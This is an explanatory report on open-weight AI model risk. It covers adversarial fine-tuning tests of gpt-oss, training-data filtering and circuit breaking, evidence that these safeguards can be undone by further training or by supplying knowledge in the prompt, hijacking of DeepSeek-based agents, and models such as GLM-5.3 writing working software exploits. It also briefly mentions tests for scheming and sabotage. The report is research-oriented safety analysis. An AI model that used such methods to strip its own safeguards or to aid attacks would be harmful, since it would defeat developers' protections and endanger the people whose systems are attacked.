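Because the retraining was expensive, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work themselves. METR (2025) did so under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft, which METR says did not change its conclusions. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights.

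METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI followed five of seven suggestions for getting the best performance out of the model, but only two of six for additional tests.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. It fell short only on ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory instructions. METR therefore thought this test might be especially important to the rating. The retrained gpt-oss also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have withheld the weights if the model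 had matched them.

The review also left out attackers who benefit from someone else's retraining. METR gives the example of a biology company that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model without the money or expertise needed to make it.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They had limited training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they also did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so those models' worst-case abilities are probably higher than the comparison suggests. The evidence that gpt-oss added little to existing open models is therefore stronger than the evidence that no attacker could make it dangerous.

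*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only OpenAI reported testing its model after hostile retraining. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but people who download their models can't check unpublished results.

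### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biology and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data it had not halved, and found no substantial difference in their biology scores. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model can still learn a lot from half the data.

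*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a more thorough filter. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, a program first searched for terms that often occur in papers on potentially dangerous biology. It flagged the 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pre-training that contained at least two of these terms.

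The team removed all the flagged documents from that stage. In a shorter final stage, they tried two methods. The strict one again removed every flagged document, 9.36% of the total. The other passed the flagged documents to a fine-tuned copy of ModernBERT, which cleared many as harmless, so only 4.96% of the total were removed. Even with this second check, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

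The researchers measured the effect with public multiple-choice questions about subjects related to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers were not themselves dangerous. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the team removed items that other models could answer without reading the question. On the remaining items, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing all four.

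The team found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Its test of harmless biology covered only school and college subjects. The team left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with what the filter had removed. A vaccine researcher might therefore notice a loss that these tests would miss.

The team next tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, where one step adjusts the weights after a batch of 16 passages. This was more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pre-training had lasted. The researchers compared filtering with one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which tries to disrupt the way a finished model processes harmful text:

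| What the researchers did to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Trained it further on the missing biology | Held much longer | Failed much sooner |
| Put the relevant passage in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Trained it further and supplied the passage | Failed | Failed |

For the third test, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. A filtered model could answer well when given the relevant summary, because filtering had not affected its ability to read. An attacker could connect such a model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information may not need the model much. But experts are better than novices at finding the right paper, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models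 that lack specialist knowledge are also worse at searching. Combining filtering with circuit breaking blocked attacks that supplied the information with the question, but not when the researchers also retrained the model.

The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing costs would not stop a determined attacker. Good training material might be harder to get. The researchers used an existing collection of 24,453 documents from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. A collection containing dangerous instructions could be even harder to assemble, but nobody has established how much material an attacker would need.

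Models of this size are also small by current standards, since gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, because it finds that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents becomes more effective as models get larger. The subject to be forgotten was medicine, and in a model with 1.8 billion weights, learning it took 7,000 times as much computing after filtering.

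But few customers would want a general model that knew no medicine. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The company has also studied confining sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the weights. In principle, a developer could then publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for approved customers.

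Filtering has been less successful with specialised models that work with biological data such as genetic sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes attempts to recover the removed knowledge by fine-tuning such models and examining their internal numbers, and concludes that filtering alone is not enough.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post about the research, notes that some companies report filtering their data for safety but none describes its method. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether a company's filter resembles the one that worked in the experiment.

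### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a harmful ability difficult to restore once a developer has suppressed it. One approach is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the attacks stop working. Circuit breaking instead changes the numbers inside the model. Let *h* be the list of numbers that a layer of the original model produces for a harmful passage, and *h′* the list that it produces after the new training. The similarity between them is

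$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

Here *h·h′* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, as in BERT's scores for possible answers, and the denominator adjusts for their size. For harmful passages, training pushes the similarity toward zero so that the later layers can no longer use what the original numbers represented. For ordinary text, it keeps the new numbers close to the old ones.

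Inventors of such methods often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed tests by other teams and concluded that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps. A step can use many examples, so these figures are not directly comparable, but according to the reviewers, outside attackers did much better than the inventors had expected. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method, TAR, out of their experiments partly because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model.

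One explanation is that fine-tuning usually hides an ability without erasing it. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues called the change a thin "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities, which a little more training can remove. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company could disable it unintentionally by adapting a model to its own documents.

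The team also tried teaching its models false biology in place of the facts it had filtered out. It had a language model rewrite scientific papers with errors that a non-expert would not notice, then mixed these papers into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that even incorrect papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess some answers.

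Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand. Current methods may therefore discourage casual users, but they would hardly delay the well-funded team that OpenAI imagined. As of October 2025, none of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported using tamper-resistant training, while six mentioned selecting training data for safety. The researchers say private companies have limited incentives to develop such safeguards.

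### Specialist knowledge and general skills

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents. A model is unlikely to work out an obscure property of a virus from unrelated text, so removing a small number of papers can leave a gap in its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why their filter worked while two other teams had less success filtering out toxic text. Those teams' filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A model can write an insult or agree to a harmful request without specialist knowledge, and it may need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should avoid.

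Hacking is harder to filter out because it depends on the same skills as ordinary programming. For example, knowing how to find a flaw in a program helps someone repair it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit such abilities. The gpt-oss results give some reason for doubt, because the model's main weaknesses in the hacking tests were poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses so that models can complete long programming jobs, and filtering out hacking manuals would not prevent that improvement.

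That improvement has been rapid. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks without human guidance. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss could not complete a simulated network attack without hints was useful in August 2025, but it is a poor guide to what later open-weight models can do. Better reasoning may also make it less effective to filter biology data out of training, if a model can infer some of the missing facts from what it did learn.

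### Inkling and release in stages

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Murati worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses about 41 billion at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). It accepts text, images and sound. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes a smaller version with 276 billion weights.

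Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company assessed both models. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned the models to estimate their worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and risks to vulnerable users.

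Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, for instance because it accepts images or is easy to customise. OpenAI had estimated marginal risk from test scores alone, and listed this as a limitation.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing future models in stages, gradually widening access to the same model, whereas OpenAI had published successively larger versions of GPT-2. A small group would use the model first through an API, followed by the public under monitoring. Customers could also fine-tune it on Thinking Machines' servers before anyone received the weights. People who defend computer systems would get early access so they could fix weaknesses, and approved researchers could study the weights. The company could stop at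 any stage, and might never publish the weights of a model it considered too dangerous.

Staged release would let the developer learn how people use the model before giving up control of it. It is also one of the few precautions that could help against hacking, since it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable software even if nobody can remove the hacking skill from the model. But access has to stay limited long enough for companies to install the fixes, and someone else may publish a similar model before then.

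Casper and colleagues discuss a more technical intermediate stage, in which users run most of a model on their own machines and the developer keeps some layers on its servers. Constantly exchanging data with those servers would slow the model down. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, though researchers do not yet know how difficult this would be for a large model.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the stage between an API and open weights. Fortune reports that the company's revenue comes from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on its servers, and that it does not plan to make money from Inkling. Keeping a future model at that stage could therefore be profitable as well as cautious. Axios pointed out that releasing Inkling's weights did not commit the company to releasing those of later models.

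The company released Inkling's weights on the day it launched the model, so the public stages are still untested. It has promised a more detailed framework, but in its July 2026 post it did not specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop. Until it publishes these criteria, outsiders cannot check whether a decision to widen access follows from the test results. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's definition of High.

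## DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, 2025 to 2026: open weights as competition between firms and countries

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1, but kept the weights private and hid the full reasoning from customers. DeepSeek's licence let anyone use R1, sell it or train other models on its answers. By late 2026 American companies were building their products on Chinese open-weight models, and Congress was asking those companies to explain their choice.

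### R1 and the price of reasoning

R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek made it from its earlier V3 model by reinforcement learning. In training, the model attempted problems with checkable answers several times each, and the training program adjusted the weights to favour the successful attempts. A preliminary version, which was given no worked examples at this stage, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% accuracy on an American mathematics contest. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on it in DeepSeek's own tests, against 79.2% for o1.

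DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Llama. A Qwen version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same contest. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size, the model scored 47.0%. Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, produced the better small model and cost less.

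A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Investors had mistaken the $5.576 million cost of V3's training run for the full cost of building a leading model, and concluded that developers would need fewer chips. But cheaper models can increase total demand for computing because people use them more. Nvidia was worth $5 trillion by the following October.

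DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. Altman promised to bring some releases forward. On 31 January OpenAI launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10 and $4.40. It had announced the model in December, so the lower price was not entirely a response to DeepSeek. Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark the same day in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority, and that he expected the company's lead to be smaller than before.

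### Qwen's spread

Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023. In April 2025 it released Qwen3, a set of eight models that ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights and covered 119 languages and dialects. All eight came under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a developer could start with a small model on a laptop and move to a larger one under the same terms.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. Permissive licences probably helped, since 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. The download counts have the weaknesses that Friedman and Longpre described,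 and many derived models are merely compressed copies.

Use by paying customers is better evidence. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb built a customer service agent with Qwen, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap". Alibaba has not released the weights of every model. It offered Qwen3-Max, its strongest model of September 2025, only as a hosted service.

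### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding, which is programming the parts of a website that visitors see. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that no Chinese model had led the leaderboard before. The result is weak evidence of how K3 compares on other kinds of work, such as long research tasks.

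K3's design reflects a shortage of chips. Kyle Chan testified to the House Select Committee on China that American export controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital had pushed Chinese developers toward more efficient engineering. One such technique, which K3 uses, is to process each token with only some of the model's weights. The model keeps much of the ability of a very large network, but each token takes about as much computing as it would in a far smaller one.

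### Why a company gives away an expensive model

Once weights are public, any company with suitable servers can sell access to the model, and customers can compare prices for an identical product. The Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes prices toward the cost of computing. DeepSeek's own figures suggest how far prices could fall. It calculated that running V3 and R1 for one day in February 2025 cost $87,072 in chip time, at $2 per chip per hour. If it had billed every token at R1's prices, it would have earned $562,027, about six and a half times as much. Its real income was much lower because it offered discounts and let people use its app for free.

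A host as efficient as DeepSeek, with no training costs to recover, could therefore have charged a fraction of R1's price, which was 1/27 of o1's. But American hosts at first charged more than DeepSeek, probably because few could run the model as efficiently.

The developer loses sales to these hosts, but a rival selling a closed model of similar ability can no longer set its own price. This appeals to a company that makes its money elsewhere. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a customer who adopts Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers to run it. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing was more about culture than business and helped attract talented people. Google had similar reasons for releasing Parsey, as Meta did for Llama.

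Chinese developers have a further reason to publish weights, because many foreign companies would not send customer records to a server in China but can run downloaded weights on their own machines. Publishing also lets a developer with few chips reach customers who get their computing power elsewhere.

The Chinese government encourages open releases. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", though he also warned about how fast AI was advancing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei: give the weights away, sell services around them and profit from the resulting dependence. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how factories in China that use open models generate industrial data that can improve later systems, a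 process that American chip controls do little to prevent.

### One job at five prices

Suppose a company has a model read 10 million tokens of customer messages and write 1 million tokens of replies. At the developers' launch prices, the job costs:

| Model | Launch | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (closed) | December 2024 | $15 / $60 | $210.00 |
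| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | January 2025 | $0.55 / $2.19 | $7.69 |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | July 2025 | $0.60 / $2.50 | $8.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | September 2025 | $3 / $15 | $45.00 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | $3 / $15 | $45.00 |

R1 cost about 4% as much as o1. K3 costs over five times as much as K2 did and the same as a closed model that Anthropic launched ten months earlier, although K3 is more capable. Reasoning models also differ in how many tokens they write before answering, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer.

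When K3's weights came out, most of the seven providers charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence may be one reason competition had not lowered the price. A larger host needs an agreement with Moonshot, which can ask for a share of the revenue, and a host that has to pay Moonshot cannot cut its price to the cost of computing. This lets Moonshot recover some of its training costs, but customers benefit less from the open weights.

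### Nvidia buys the library

Nvidia gains from any popular model that people run on its chips, whoever made it. Google designs its own chips, and other large developers of closed models are trying to reduce what they pay Nvidia. Thousands of smaller companies running open-weight models have less bargaining power and are less likely to design a chip. Nvidia also publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed worries about Chinese models by saying "open-source models that are excellent should be used".

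In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the site open. Hugging Face needs money to store and deliver very large files, and Nvidia has good reason to keep downloads free. But rival chipmakers may worry that models in formats suited to their hardware will become harder to find. The purchase also affects control after release, because a developer or government that wants a dangerous model taken down has to ask Hugging Face, whose owner will now profit when people run models.

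### Three months, then four

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch's update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Models rarely take all the same tests, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together. The expected score is

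$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get 50%. If *a* were 0.1, a model eight points more capable should get 69%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all known scores, then compares when closed and open models reached the same capability.

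The average gap was about 7 points in the earlier estimate and 8 points in the later one. A 7-point gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The one-month increase is small, and the exact figure depends on which models happened to come out in each period.

An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and measured each open model's lag from the release of the first closed model to match its score. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a GPT-5.4 model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

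Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understated open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. According to the same analysis, tests can also overstate the lag, because hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which lowers their scores. Epoch separately estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability, so the general figure is a poor guide to any particular danger.

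### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees also received classified briefings and met privately with officials, researchers and companies.

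The committees concluded that American companies already use these models widely, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. They also said that Chinese developers owed much of their progress to American models, and that China was deliberately creating dependence and had begun to charge for it. Finally, they found that the risks were growing.

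Anysphere is the clearest case. It built its programming model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, and SpaceX bought the company in August at a valuation of $60 billion. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX also has a commercial reason to phase them out, because it develops the competing Grok models.

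The committees relied partly on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, to measure the scale of use. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens requested from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* makes the stronger claim that Chinese models alone received nearly the same percentage.

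The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the total, because OpenRouter does not record models that companies run themselves. The data could also overstate the total, because people use OpenRouter to shop around between models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Shares of tokens and spending can also differ widely. If closed models cost 27 times as much per token, as o1 did compared with R1, open models with 60% of the tokens would receive only about 5% of the money.

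Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast* that Chinese models went from 1% to 30% of global AI workloads between late 2024 and the end of 2025. These figures closely match those from OpenRouter, where Chinese models' share rose from 1.2% to peaks of nearly 30%, but OpenRouter is a single marketplace and cannot represent global workloads.

In the committees' price comparison, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. The comparison leaves out the cost of running a model on one's own servers, and it fits R1 in 2025 better than K3 in 2026.

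There is less evidence that Chinese models have caused harm than that companies use them. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the investigation did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies. Uren found the discussion of security "a bit handwavy" because the committees warned of problems that ordinary tests might miss, which could be true of any model. DoorDash said it checked the files before using them and treated the models' output and proposed actions as untrusted.

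The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which outsiders hijacked software agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often as agents built on leading American ones. That matters to a company whose agent reads messages from strangers. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so open weights were not the cause. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese government planted a hidden flaw in a model, but there is no known way to rule one out.

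The committees compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American taxpayers are spending $5 billion to remove. The comparison fits the cost of replacement better than it fits the question of control. A company that has downloaded Kimi K2.5 can keep running it whatever Moonshot or Beijing decides, although the company depends on China for the next version.

Of the 12 recommendations, Uren gave the most praise to a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and guaranteed government customers. The committees also want companies to record which models their products contain, and they would ban Chinese models from federal systems. They propose giving American developers lawful access to the output of closed American models for training, which Uren expected OpenAI and Anthropic to resist. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is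 the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that Zuckerberg has also asked for help, arguing that restrictions on training data put American developers at a disadvantage.

### The quarrel over distillation

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the House Select Committee on China considered this "highly likely" in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, the National Security Agency and two other agencies warned of distillation on an "industrial" scale.

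DeepSeek replied in material published with its September 2025 *Nature* article on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained V3, the model underneath R1, on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the article, could not be certain that this account was complete. But he thought DeepSeek probably had no need to copy, because other laboratories had repeated its method successfully.

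An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and asks lawmakers not to confuse it with theft. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that when the committees opened their investigation, they said distillation could be legitimate but objected to fake accounts, evasion of access controls and breaches of contract.

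Evidence of fake accounts shows misconduct but not how much a model gained from it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before K3. That was enough time to fine-tune a model on Fable's answers, but probably not enough for Fable to have contributed to K3's pre-training. DeepSeek's small models showed how much such fine-tuning can help. An outsider would need Moonshot's training data to settle the matter.

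If distillation is important, it also changes what the capability lag means, because a developer that learns from the leader's answers can follow closely without being able to overtake. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired a House hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, called the reported copying a "silver lining" because it showed that China still relied on American work (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*).

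### Faster, or more widely shared?

Altman's promise to bring releases forward is direct evidence that R1 hurried a competitor, but it does not show that open weights were the cause, because a closed R1 with the same abilities and prices might have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by comparing how companies reacted to strong open models and to equally strong closed ones. The most useful records would be planned launch dates and the time set aside for safety tests, which companies seldom publish. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes from cutting safety, so an earlier launch with its safety tests intact would matter less.

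The lag cannot answer the question, because it would stay at four months if open and closed models both improved twice as fast.

There is better evidence that open release has spread the ability to use and adapt strong models. Anysphere could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic in programming tools without pre-training a model. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep such abilities from people elsewhere, and questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

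The ability to build these models has spread much less. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Chinese models took the top three places on OpenRouter in October 2026. Many users who left a few American suppliers therefore now rely on a few Chinese ones. How much power these users gained depends on how easily they could leave again. Researchers can test this by seeing whether hosts and customers move to other models when Moonshot asks for money under K3's licence. It would be a harsher test if Beijing restricted foreign access to its most advanced models, which the House committees say it has reportedly considered. Companies that could not train a successor or find another supplier would then fall further behind with every new release.

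## GLM-5.3, 2026: the dispute over hacking ability in open models

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic had a model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, but let only approved defenders use it. Six weeks after Z.ai's announcement, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. By then the industry was arguing in public about whether governments should restrict such releases.

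### Four to seven months behind

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in programs and breaking codes. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while eight were meant for specialists with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

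The second test was a complete attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may fail by losing track of a long task, regardless of its hacking skill. Nobody defended the network and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

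Together the tests showed a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That is close to Epoch's estimate of four months for general ability, but AISI warned against applying its figure to anything except hacking. It also said the result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

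Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Refusals hardly hindered the testers.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark gives credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2, while The Decoder puts the average of the leading American models at 76.2%. On that evidence, open models were still far behind at turning flaws into working attacks, the hardest part of hacking.

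### What Z.ai released

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the model entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Other skilled teams could in principle have tried the same thing, so a safety test of a released model may be a poor guide to what the model can do after a few more months of training.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it trailed only those two, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Because of these skills, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for safety testing and at first gave access only to selected security partners. The delay lasted less than five weeks, since CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as a released open-weight model by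 17 September.

According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training stays with a downloaded copy.

Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. It argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced tools for defence, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models.

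### Anthropic's tests

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) set out Anthropic's case on 29 September, comparing GLM-5.3 mainly with Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The six-attempt difference is too small to rank the two models. These figures are much lower than Kimi K3's 32% because they give no credit for partial progress.

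Anthropic's other benchmark tests whether a model can take full control of a running program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while the earlier open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in none. GLM-5.2 had also failed every task.

Researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3, which found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took less than an hour of human attention over a day. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a researcher's time. Anthropic ran these experiments in isolated systems and reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainers. The results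 show that someone who knows what to ask for can now use these models to build such an attack with little labour, but they don't show how much the models would help novices.

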